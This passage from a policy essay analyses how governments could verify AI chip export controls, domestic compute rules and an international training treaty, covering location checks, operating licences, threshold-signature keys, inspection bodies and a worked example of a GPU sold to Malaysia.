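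With higher ceilings, better chip features could help by reducing the error in the accounts of declared chips, which may be as large as the hidden stock. Kimpson and colleagues' best result for power meters might let governments account for all but 6 per cent of the work done by 20 million H100-equivalents. The missing work would equal the output of 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Cutting the error to 1.4 per cent would match the AI Futures Project's high estimate for hidden chips. After that, improving the accounts further would help less than finding another secret site. In practice, finding secret sites probably becomes more useful before the error falls that far, because a cheat can train a model more easily on one hidden cluster than on time stolen from thousands of declared machines.

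The features could also stop the hidden stock from growing if they included operating licences that expire. A chip that only signs reports is just as useful to a secret project, because its owner can ignore the reports, but a chip that needs a new licence every month would soon stop working. Waiting for the older, unlicensed chips to break may not help enough. Suppose half of a hidden stock failed over four years, while algorithms improved threefold each year and the treaty had to lower its ceiling 81-fold to keep up. The surviving chips could reach the new ceiling in about a fortieth of the time the full stock had needed to reach the old one.

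Governments therefore have good reason to start recording chip sales and resales well before they have a treaty or better chips. The AI Futures Project's estimate assumes the cheating state has a year's head start, and a buyer who hides chips before anyone keeps records has much less to falsify later.

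## Who should check the evidence?

Sales records, location checks and power readings achieve nothing until somebody examines them and acts on the results. Most proposals leave this to "the verifier", but the work consists of five jobs that different organisations could do:

- holding the keys that vouch for genuine chips, sign firmware or issue licences
- running the servers that question the chips and receive their answers
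- seeing the raw data behind those answers
- judging whether somebody has broken the rules
- acting on the judgement, for example with a fine or a ban on further sales.

Each job can be abused in a different way. Whoever issues the certificates for chips' identity keys could make an ordinary computer look like a thousand H100s. Whoever runs the server could record a pass that never happened. An employee with the raw data could sell it to a competitor, and an official who judges violations could be lenient with a favoured company.

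### The vendor

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software gives the company three of the five jobs. A customer who opts in installs a small program on each server, which streams readings to Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia, the readings cover power use, temperature, how busy each GPU is, memory bandwidth, the state of the links, errors, and driver and firmware versions. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* reports that the program works out location from network and configuration data rather than GPS. An operator could probably falsify such data more easily than the timing of a signed reply.

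Attestation also runs on Nvidia's servers. A regulator could check the GPUs' signed measurements on its own server, but it would still need Nvidia's reference values and Nvidia's assurance that each key is inside a real chip. Nobody in this system is responsible for judging whether a customer has broken an export rule.

In its December 2025 announcement, Nvidia presented the software as a way to keep data centres running, save energy and find failing parts, and did not mention smuggling. In October 2026, MIT Technology Review asked whether the software could be used against smuggling. Nvidia did not answer directly, but said that known diversion was "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Two months later, Huang described the software to the Senate as a tool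 against smuggling.

Representative Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could build the safeguards in the Chip Security Act. In the same MIT Technology Review article, he said he did not ask why the company wasn't already using them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), he plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced GPUs to have a valid licence before they could connect. Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account, but the technical claim is easy to believe. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as having called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already run on H100s. If Foster is right, the main obstacle was Nvidia's unwillingness to check its customers.

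The Megaspeed case shows why a vendor might hesitate. The Singapore company bought so many chips that any finding against it would have reflected badly on Nvidia's decisions to sell. US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In August 2025, while Commerce Department agents were investigating Megaspeed, Nvidia's general counsel emailed them about the case. The agents declined to meet him. Some officials thought the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. This account comes from The New York Times, as relayed in Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, and nobody has yet proved that Megaspeed diverted chips.

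Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee to oversee export controls. These changes may make the company better at spotting suspicious buyers, but it still has a financial interest in making the sale.

### Exporters and cloud companies

Server makers and resellers know their buyers better than Nvidia does, but they have the same conflict of interest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* describes the March 2026 indictment of three men for conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China. One of them was a co-founder, executive vice president and board member of the company. None of the men has been convicted, but if the charges are true, a duty to report suspicious sales would have done little, because one of the company's own leaders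 took part in the scheme. The Chip Security Act would rely on companies' own checks, so someone outside the companies would have to test a sample of those checks.

Chip owners check evidence more reliably when a violation would hurt them. Alphabet reportedly tracks the location of its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). A cloud company has a strong reason to notice a missing chip, but much less reason to notice that a paying customer belongs to a banned organisation.

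The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests a narrower job for cloud companies. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm the notice before providing the chips. The Board compares this to airlines checking passenger lists and banks checking customers' identities. The job suits a company with mixed motives because it requires no judgment, and an auditor can later compare the notices with the company's bills. This check would not cover developers who own their chips.

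### The national regulator

Unlike a company, a regulator has no sale to lose and can compel people to answer, but BIS has very few people to do this abroad. In June 2025 it had 12 export control officers overseas, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad. Kessler, who runs BIS, asked Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) for enough money to raise that number to 65 and to expand the whole enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. He testified that his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

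The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks on buyers and users in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, covering every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to chemicals. If 10,000 exported AI chips spread over 1,000 sites did not respond to a location check, visiting each site once would take more than half as many checks as BIS made that year. The agency's work is also growing. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to five countries that it lists as having a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), unless the company receiving them or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

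More inspectors would not be enough, because BIS has failed to use some of the evidence it already had. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks that BIS had planned on goods sent to China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024. In 2024 BIS selected 174 shipments for checks out of 1.79 million, or about one in 10,000, although most of the total was probably harmless goods. The auditors found 99 of the checks still open in BIS's computer system. Inspectors had never carried out 23 of these, and the other 76 were past their deadlines, half by more than a year. In 13 cases with bad or inconclusive results, BIS had not put the Chinese parties on its watch list.

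Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors because the computer system can't send reminders and staff had to look up each case by hand. BIS agreed to fix the problem. In an earlier audit of checks on exports to Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that BIS had no detailed procedures for such checks and that inspectors' evidence did not always reach their supervisors. The calculations behind random inspection depend on inspectors making every planned visit and somebody acting on a bad result. A location system would produce far more results than BIS handles now, so the agency needs people and software to follow them up before it needs better chips.

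BIS also belongs to the Commerce Department, which both promotes and restricts American exports, and it depends on vendors for much of its information. In March 2026 two senators asked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to find out whether Huang's remarks on smuggling had misled the officials who approved chip sales to China (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). Congress can also investigate the regulator. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

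### Private auditors

Auditors could supply the staff that regulators lack, and Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. A familiar risk is that a company will choose an auditor who won't cause trouble.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

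An AI regulator could copy all three changes. Repeating an audit of training compute is harder than measuring a chimney again, but a second auditor could recalculate the total from the same logs and cloud bills. Finding skilled auditors would be the bigger problem, because many of the people who understand large training runs work for the companies under audit, or may hope to.

### How nuclear and chemical inspectors divide the work

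The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires each state to run a national accounting system for nuclear material. Plant operators record their material, and the national authority collects the records and reports to the IAEA. The agency's inspectors test those reports by examining the plant's books, measuring some of the material themselves and using seals and cameras. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors, not its inspectors, judges whether a state has complied, and can refer a violation to the UN Security Council.

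The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a similar structure. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member appoints a National Authority as its point of contact with the organisation. The member state collects declarations from its chemical companies and sends them to the OPCW, whose inspectors then visit a selection of plants.

An AI treaty could use the same division. Chinese and American authorities would each collect declarations from their own country's developers, so foreign inspectors could test samples instead of obtaining every company's full records. Since a national authority might help its own companies cheat, the inspectors would also need evidence that the authority couldn't edit, such as signed reports from chips or readings from the inspectors' own sensors.

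The chemical treaty also has useful rules about secrecy. During the most intrusive inspections, the host may cover sensitive displays, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present. A neutral computing facility that releases only "pass" or "fail" would limit disclosure in much the same way. Under both systems, states can also reject individual inspectors without rejecting inspection altogether, which would help if Beijing suspected that an inspector worked for American intelligence.

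Finding facts and assigning blame can be separate jobs too. In Syria, the OPCW's fact-finding mission could at first determine whether somebody had used a chemical weapon, but not who. A joint body of the UN and the OPCW assigned responsibility until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The OPCW's members then voted to give that power to the organisation itself. States would find it easier to agree on an AI inspectorate that only reported facts, but they would have to settle in advance who draws the conclusions.

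These systems would be too slow for an AI treaty. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, but the IAEA's board didn't find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and the Security Council didn't impose sanctions until December 2006. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP in 290 days, so an AI treaty would need deadlines of days or weeks for answering questions and admitting inspectors. Enforcement would also transfer badly, because the United States and China can each veto any Security Council action against themselves.

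A right to inspect may also go unused. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only with a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member has demanded one since the treaty took effect in 1997. An accusation can damage relations or expose an intelligence source. Routine random inspections avoid these risks because they don't require an accusation.

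### The rival itself

The other party to a treaty has as strong a motive as anyone to find violations. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and each drew its own conclusions. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. A rival also has an interest in learning more than the treaty allows, and possibly in making false accusations.

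Argentina and Brazil have combined bilateral and international nuclear inspections since the early 1990s. Their joint agency sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear sites, and the IAEA also inspects both countries. Each country takes part in the inspections, and outsiders have reason to trust the result. The United States and China would find this arrangement much harder to accept, because Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear weapons and were already ending their rivalry when they set it up. Even so, mixed teams under an international body look more practical than a purely bilateral system or a neutral inspectorate that both powers have to trust completely.

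| Checker | Access | Technical skill | Conflict of interest | Risk to secrets | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | Keys and firmware; customers' data if they opt in | Highest on its own chips | Earns money from the buyers it checks | Sees how customers use their chips | Good with many customers, poor with a rival state |
| Exporter or cloud company | Sales records, bills and servers | High on its own systems | Loses business by reporting a customer | Already has much of the data | Good with most customers |
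| National regulator | Legal powers at home; needs cooperation abroad | Short of specialists | Trade policy and political pressure | One agency may hold many companies' secrets | Good at home, weak abroad |
| Private auditor | Whatever the law or contract allows | Depends on a small pool of experts | Wants to be hired again | May also work for competitors | Good if confidentiality rules are strong |
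| Rival state | Whatever the treaty allows | High | Gains from spying | Highest | Only if inspections are mutual |
| International body | Whatever the treaty allows | Has to recruit or borrow it | Pressure from powerful members | Staff may pass secrets to their governments | Best between states |

### Sharing control of a key

If a treaty used operating licences, no state would want another to hold the only signing key. A threshold signature lets a group share the key, so a licence could require approval from, for example, any three of five governments.

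The method relies on the fact that three points determine a quadratic curve, while two points do not. Suppose the secret key is a number *s*. A setup program chooses random numbers *a* and *b*, defines the curve

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²,

and gives the five governments the values *f*(1), *f*(2), *f*(3), *f*(4) and *f*(5). Any three of them could work out the curve and find *s*, which is its value at zero. With the toy curve 7 + 2*x* + *x*², the first three governments hold 10, 15 and 22, and the key is 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

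The governments never need to assemble the key. In a suitable signature scheme, each one signs the licence with its own share, and a computer combines the three partial signatures using the same weights (3, −3 and 1 in the toy example). The result is identical to a signature made with *s*, so the chip can check it with a single public key. The governments can also generate their shares jointly, so nobody has the whole key, even during setup.

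A simpler design would store five public keys on the chip and require three ordinary signatures. This would show which governments had approved the licence, but replacing a government would mean updating every chip. With a threshold signature, the group can issue new shares without changing the chips.

Sharing works well against theft. If a licence needed three of five shares, and each share had an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, a thief would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting three. Sharing works less well against political obstruction, because when a licence needs *k* of *n* governments, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it. Under a three-of-five rule, any three governments can block a licence. Requiring four would make unauthorised licences harder to issue, but any two governments could then stop the chips.

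The choice of members therefore matters more than the mathematics. If the five were the United States, China and three American allies, the United States and two allies could license their own chips and refuse to renew China's licences. If every licence needed both American and Chinese approval, either country could shut down the other's chips by letting their licences expire. A state with a large hidden stock of unlicensed chips would suffer less from such a shutdown, and might provoke one. Smaller governments with shares would also face pressure from countries they depend on for trade or defence, and encryption can't protect them from that.

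The governments could reverse the default, so that chips kept running unless three of them signed an order to stop. A deadlock would then do no damage, but an owner could keep a chip offline so that the order never arrived. Aarne and Petrie consider several remedies for disagreements, including extending the current rules and giving chips baseline rules to fall back on. Either would keep honest data centres open during a dispute, but would also give more time to a state that had caused the dispute in order to cheat.

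Shared licensing also fails if one company can still sign firmware alone. Nvidia, which has to obey American law, could issue an update that skipped the licence check or disabled the chips. The same group of governments would therefore have to approve firmware too, and diplomatic negotiations might delay urgent security fixes. The governments could agree in advance to let a technical committee approve fixes that don't change the licensing code.

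### An arrangement for each goal

For export control, the vendor should certify the keys, independent operators should run the landmark servers, and owners should answer for chips that don't respond. BIS should keep the registry, judge suspicious patterns and impose penalties. Fleet Intelligence could supply leads, but Nvidia should not decide which customers to investigate. BIS is the weak point, because it has a backlog of checks and sits inside a department that also promotes exports. If BIS regularly published how many missing chips it had followed up, Congress could at least see whether the system was working.

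A domestic regulator could have developers calculate their own training compute, cloud companies confirm it where they can, and auditors check a sample. The regulator should assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund, then judge violations itself, subject to appeal in court. A fair objection is that there aren't enough qualified auditors. Banning auditors from later working for developers they audited would make them more independent but shrink the pool further, so the first audits should probably cover only the few largest developers.

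Under a treaty, national authorities would collect declarations, and teams drawn from both states and an international body would test them. Sensitive data would stay inside a jointly guarded facility. The international body would report the facts by a fixed deadline, and each state would decide how to respond. No foreign government would hold a key that could stop the chips. The two states with the most to gain from a biased judgement would therefore be the ones judging, and nobody could force either to obey, though no existing institution could do that anyway. A shared set of facts would still make it harder for either state to invent a violation or deny a real one.

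## Can features built for one goal serve another?

If export controls, domestic regulation and a treaty could use the same chip features, all three would cost less and a treaty could start sooner. Some parts of each feature transfer. For example, a chip's identity key works the same way no matter who requests a signature. But every feature also depends on someone to sign its firmware, run its servers or keep its records, and a rival state may refuse to rely on an American company or agency for that.

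### Location checks in a treaty's chip register

Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations. Location checks built for export control could help keep such a register up to date, using the same chip keys, signing procedure and delay calculations.

A definition of an AI chip written for one goal might also serve another. Aarne and Petrie suggest the US export category 3A090 as a starting point. After officials revised it in October 2023, buyers seem to have stopped finding legal ways around it and turned to smuggling, which suggests that it covers the right chips.

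The landmark servers would need new operators. Avellar expects chip manufacturers to run them, but warns that anyone who controls a landmark can falsify its timings. China would have little reason to trust a fast reply that only Nvidia had recorded. Each side could run its own landmarks, and the chips' firmware would have to answer both sets. Avellar cites an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network, so either government could easily afford a second one.

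A treaty also needs more precise locations, because inspectors need to know which building a chip is in, whereas an exporter mainly wants to know the country. A chip could show that it was within a kilometre of a landmark only if its reply arrived within about 7 millionths of a second, and signing the reply would probably take longer than that. So inspectors would still have to match chips with buildings themselves, and would mainly use pings to learn whether a chip had left the region between visits.

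BIS and the manufacturers could set up a register for export controls without anyone else's approval. A treaty register would also have to include Nvidia's chips in the United States and Huawei's in China, which American export rules don't cover. Both governments and the countries that host exported chips would have to agree to that.

### Operation counters in treaty accounts

A domestic regulator and a treaty verifier could use the same rules for counting operations, including how to treat different number formats and repeated calculations. They could also use the same format for signed reports.

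Ansari favours adapted debugging counters for domestic use, but a treaty would probably need a sealed guarantee processor. If the counters worked, that would be weak evidence that the processor could withstand attacks by a state.

Domestic regulators and treaty verifiers would also need different readings. A regulator measuring the training compute of one model needs readings only from the chips used to train it. A treaty verifier has to account for every declared chip, including those the operator says were idle. Each chip's readings would have to form an unbroken series, with each period starting from the total at which the last one ended. Aarne and Petrie also propose that chips log when they are on and off, so that owners have to explain any gaps.

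If even 2 per cent of a year's readings were missing from a fleet of a million H100s, the unexplained computation could be two and a half times a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP.

One legislature could require the domestic version from the companies it regulates. A treaty would need Nvidia, Huawei and every other AI chip maker to count in the same way, and both states to accept the device that protects the count.

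### Operating licences as training licences

Petrie's operating licence allows one chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. A regulator could reuse its signature check, meter and email delivery to license training runs. Three of the eight treaty proposals include firmware licences of this kind.

Petrie's licence controls only how long a chip runs. A 90-day run on 20,000 chips would use about 260,000 weekly licences, and a regulator could stop the run by withholding the next batch. Withholding them would also stop the chips from serving customers. To block only the training, a chip would have to detect that it was part of a large run. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that block large-scale training unless it is specifically authorised, but their design needs a guarantee processor.

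They make a similar distinction between versions of a treaty that lets states veto each other's computing. The simplest version would let each bloc disable much of the other's AI compute. A veto over only the largest new training runs would do less damage but be harder to build.

The key that signs the licences can't safely be reused for another goal. Suppose BIS licensed exported chips for three years and then agreed to share control with China. If it divided its existing key into shares, it could not prove that it had kept no copy. The two governments would have to generate a new key together and install the matching public key on every chip. With Petrie's design, a firmware update could install it. Embedded off-switches have their public keys wired into the silicon, so BIS would keep its power over those chips until they wore out.

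An exporter can impose operating licences as a condition of sale. A domestic regulator would need a new law to impose them, because no current law requires permission to train. Under a treaty, both states would have to approve the licensing rules and the firmware.

### One secure chip for every purpose

Governments could avoid these conversions by first building hardware secure enough for a treaty and using it for all three goals. An open, jointly designed guarantee processor could respond to location checks, count operations and enforce licences. But domestic regulators would pay for security they don't need, and exporters would wait years for the first chips.

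Treaty-grade hardware isn't more secure in every respect. If it relies on inspectors to find signs of tampering, it can't reliably stop a smuggled chip from working.

The bigger conflict is over control. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, guarantee processors would accept new rules only if all or a large share of the treaty's members had signed them. If China had a veto, the United States could not use the same mechanism to tighten restrictions on China. Features that only report information are much easier to share than features that restrict chips, because both governments can check where a chip is without either gaining the power to stop it.

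States might not need treaty-grade chips everywhere at first. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if only a few existed, states could use them to run agreed tests on finished models, which takes far fewer chips than monitoring all of training.

### The case for building in steps

Ansari recommends building governance in three layers, each a foundation for the next. The first is domestic regulation modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. The second is enforcement between two states. The third, multilateral verification modelled on the IAEA, would take six to eight years or more.

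The layers share very little hardware. Ansari lists 15 mechanisms across them, and only one, control of the chipmaking supply chain, appears in more than one layer. The early layers would mainly contribute registers, trained staff and experience to the later ones. This fits Ansari's advice that countries start now on common standards for chip registers, customer checks and hardware security.

He also argues that nuclear governance began with agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union and later expanded into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But states signed that treaty in 1968, four years before the first US-Soviet agreement to limit nuclear missiles, so a multilateral AI agreement might not have to wait for a bilateral one.

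Aarne and Petrie expect checks on exported chips to be among the earliest uses of hardware verification. A country enforcing its own export rules can use a mechanism that its rivals don't trust. Some buyers would want the checks too, because companies in countries that the US government suspects of diverting chips could use the checks to show that they were keeping to their licence terms.

Avellar sees export control as a chance to test methods that a later AI agreement could use. This is the most persuasive argument for starting early, because the tests would be useful even if no agreement followed. For example, they would show how often chips fail to respond even when their owners are following the rules. Treaty negotiators would need to know this before deciding how many unresponsive chips should trigger an inspection.

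Chipmakers may also come to support a shared system. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption is a bigger obstacle than engineering, and that manufacturers would prefer one multilateral standard to several national ones. If so, Nvidia would have a reason to help convert national features into international ones, but Huawei would have much less reason because it sells mainly to Chinese buyers.

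A government that waits for a treaty before starting also risks missing the opportunity to impose new chip features. Ansari estimates that chipmaking will stay concentrated enough for a few governments to impose them until about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one, but new chip designs could take until 2032 or later to spread.

### What an early version could spoil

China may reject a neutral location check if the United States has already used the technique against it, even though new keys and servers would remove much of the technical risk. China's regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 after American politicians merely proposed tracking functions for exported chips, as BusinessWorld's *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification* reported. A working American system could make Chinese officials more suspicious.

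A weak early standard could also be hard to replace. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology. Because computing capacity is growing fast, chips built to that standard could make up most of the world's capacity within two years. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group that opposes the Chip Security Act, warns that older chips could keep their vulnerabilities after the rules change. The risk is greatest for features built into the silicon, because manufacturers can't repair them with an update as they can a faulty ping.

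The Center also expects added security features to slow chips down and raise privacy concerns, which could drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. An occasional ping would take almost no computing time, so the concern about speed applies mainly to more complex features. But lost sales would weaken a treaty as well as hurt Nvidia, because a register that grew out of American exports would cover a shrinking share of the world's chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues that found that very strict export controls can speed up a rival's innovation, while very loose ones let evasion continue.

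The CAIS Action Fund replies that verification would increase exports, because without it Washington has to choose between blocking sales to risky countries and tolerating smuggling. AI Frontiers similarly suggests that location checks could help American companies sell to "swing states", which have good relations with both the United States and China. This is plausible for a country like Malaysia, but only if Washington relaxes its rules in return.

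Powers granted for one purpose already show signs of spreading:

- According to the Center, the Senate's 2025 version of the Chip Security Act would have had officials study ways to check chips' workloads and to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips.
- AI Frontiers raised the possibility of automatic geofencing as an addition to location checks.
- Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, at first optional, will become compulsory for specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, which will have to use it to verify their chips for BIS audits, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported.
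- Representative Foster, who co-sponsored the location bill, plans another that would require operating licences.

All of this happened in public, and some of it may be justified. But a customer who buys a chip with a location check in 2027 has no guarantee that the check will still be the chip's only control in 2030. Ansari also relays a warning that corrupt or oppressive governments could misuse chip registers.

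### The Clipper Chip comparison

Opponents often compare chip controls to the NSA's Clipper Chip. Each message the chip encrypted carried a "Law Enforcement Access Field", which let officials recover the message's key. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the system, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip, according to the Center.

The researcher, Matt Blaze, showed that users could forge the access field by trying about 65,000 random values, then keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The Center incorrectly describes the flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access. The closest parallel for AI chips is an owner who bypasses a control while the chip still appears to comply.

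The CAIS Action Fund gives three reasons why a location check differs from the Clipper Chip: it needs no new hardware, it can't read customers' data, and companies would run it openly, whereas the Clipper Chip used secret algorithms. These are good reasons for location checks that use pings. They are much weaker for operating licences, which can stop a customer's work and rely on a signing key that would endanger every chip if someone stole it. The first reason doesn't apply at all to off-switches wired into the silicon, because they need new hardware.

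Nvidia distinguishes optional software that the user controls from a hardwired kill switch, which it compares to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. A compulsory ping falls between the two, because it is software that the owner is not allowed to turn off.

### Legal limits, open designs and separate keys

Narrow legal limits, such as the Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches, restrain officials acting under that law. They help limit the spread of powers until a later Congress changes the law, but they do little for neutrality because China can't enforce an American statute.

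Open designs help more with neutrality. A rival's engineers could look for hidden functions, and independent researchers could find flaws before millions of chips had them. Openness would not stop a government from announcing a new power and adding it.

Separate keys would make such an addition harder. A chip could accept location requests signed with one key and licences signed with another, so an agency with only the location key could not stop the chip. But whoever signs the firmware can change these rules. Separate keys therefore protect the owner only if no single party can issue firmware, or if the owner can refuse an update and keep using the chip.

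None of these safeguards forces anyone to replace a weak standard. Governments could give the first standard an expiry date and avoid hardwiring features that might need to change. Lost sales are harder to prevent because, even with every safeguard in place, some buyers will prefer a comparable chip without the controls.

### A chip sold to Malaysia in 2027

Suppose Nvidia sells a Rubin GPU in 2027 to a cloud company in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. BIS records the chip's public key, owner and address. The chip can't answer pings in transit, so the checks begin when the company installs it. Each month a landmark server in Singapore pings the chip and receives a signed reply within 3 milliseconds, which shows that the chip is no more than 450 km away and therefore not in China.

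BIS could also use a method that Avellar calls a random return request. The company would have 24 to 48 hours to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate, where staff would check its identity. Neither method would reveal that a Chinese developer was renting the GPU.

In 2030 the United States and China agree on a training ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, and Malaysia joins the treaty. Malaysia declares the GPU, which adds it to the treaty's register. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter the register this way. Officials compare the declaration with the manufacturer's sales records.

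| Part of the system | Export control, 2027 | Treaty, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Nvidia fuses it into the chip | The same key, if China accepts that Nvidia kept no copy |
| Landmarks | Nvidia runs them | Each side runs its own, after a firmware update |
| Exact location | The owner reports an address | Inspectors find the chip and seal its server |
| Random returns | To an American embassy or consulate | To a jointly run facility |
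| Use of the chip | No check | Power sensors, network taps and re-runs of declared work |
| Firmware | Nvidia signs it | Both sides have to approve it |

With three years of location records, China could confirm that the GPU had signed each random number, but it would have to trust the landmark's operator about how long each reply took. Investigators could use the records to look for chips that had disappeared, but the two sides would have to start a new location history that both could trust.

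The GPU also has no counter that a treaty could rely on. One GPU hardly matters, since it performs about 5 × 10^22 FLOP a year at 40 per cent utilisation, but 2,000 of them could reach the ceiling in a year. Aarne and Petrie hope that owners could send some older chips back for new security hardware. This GPU shares a rack and very fast links with 71 others, so adding a guarantee processor might mean rebuilding the whole rack.

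If Malaysia had stayed out of the treaty, inspectors would have had no right to enter the data centre. The United States could have threatened to stop selling chips to the cloud company unless it admitted the inspectors. But China would have depended on an American export rule for its evidence, and the company could have bought its next chips from Huawei.
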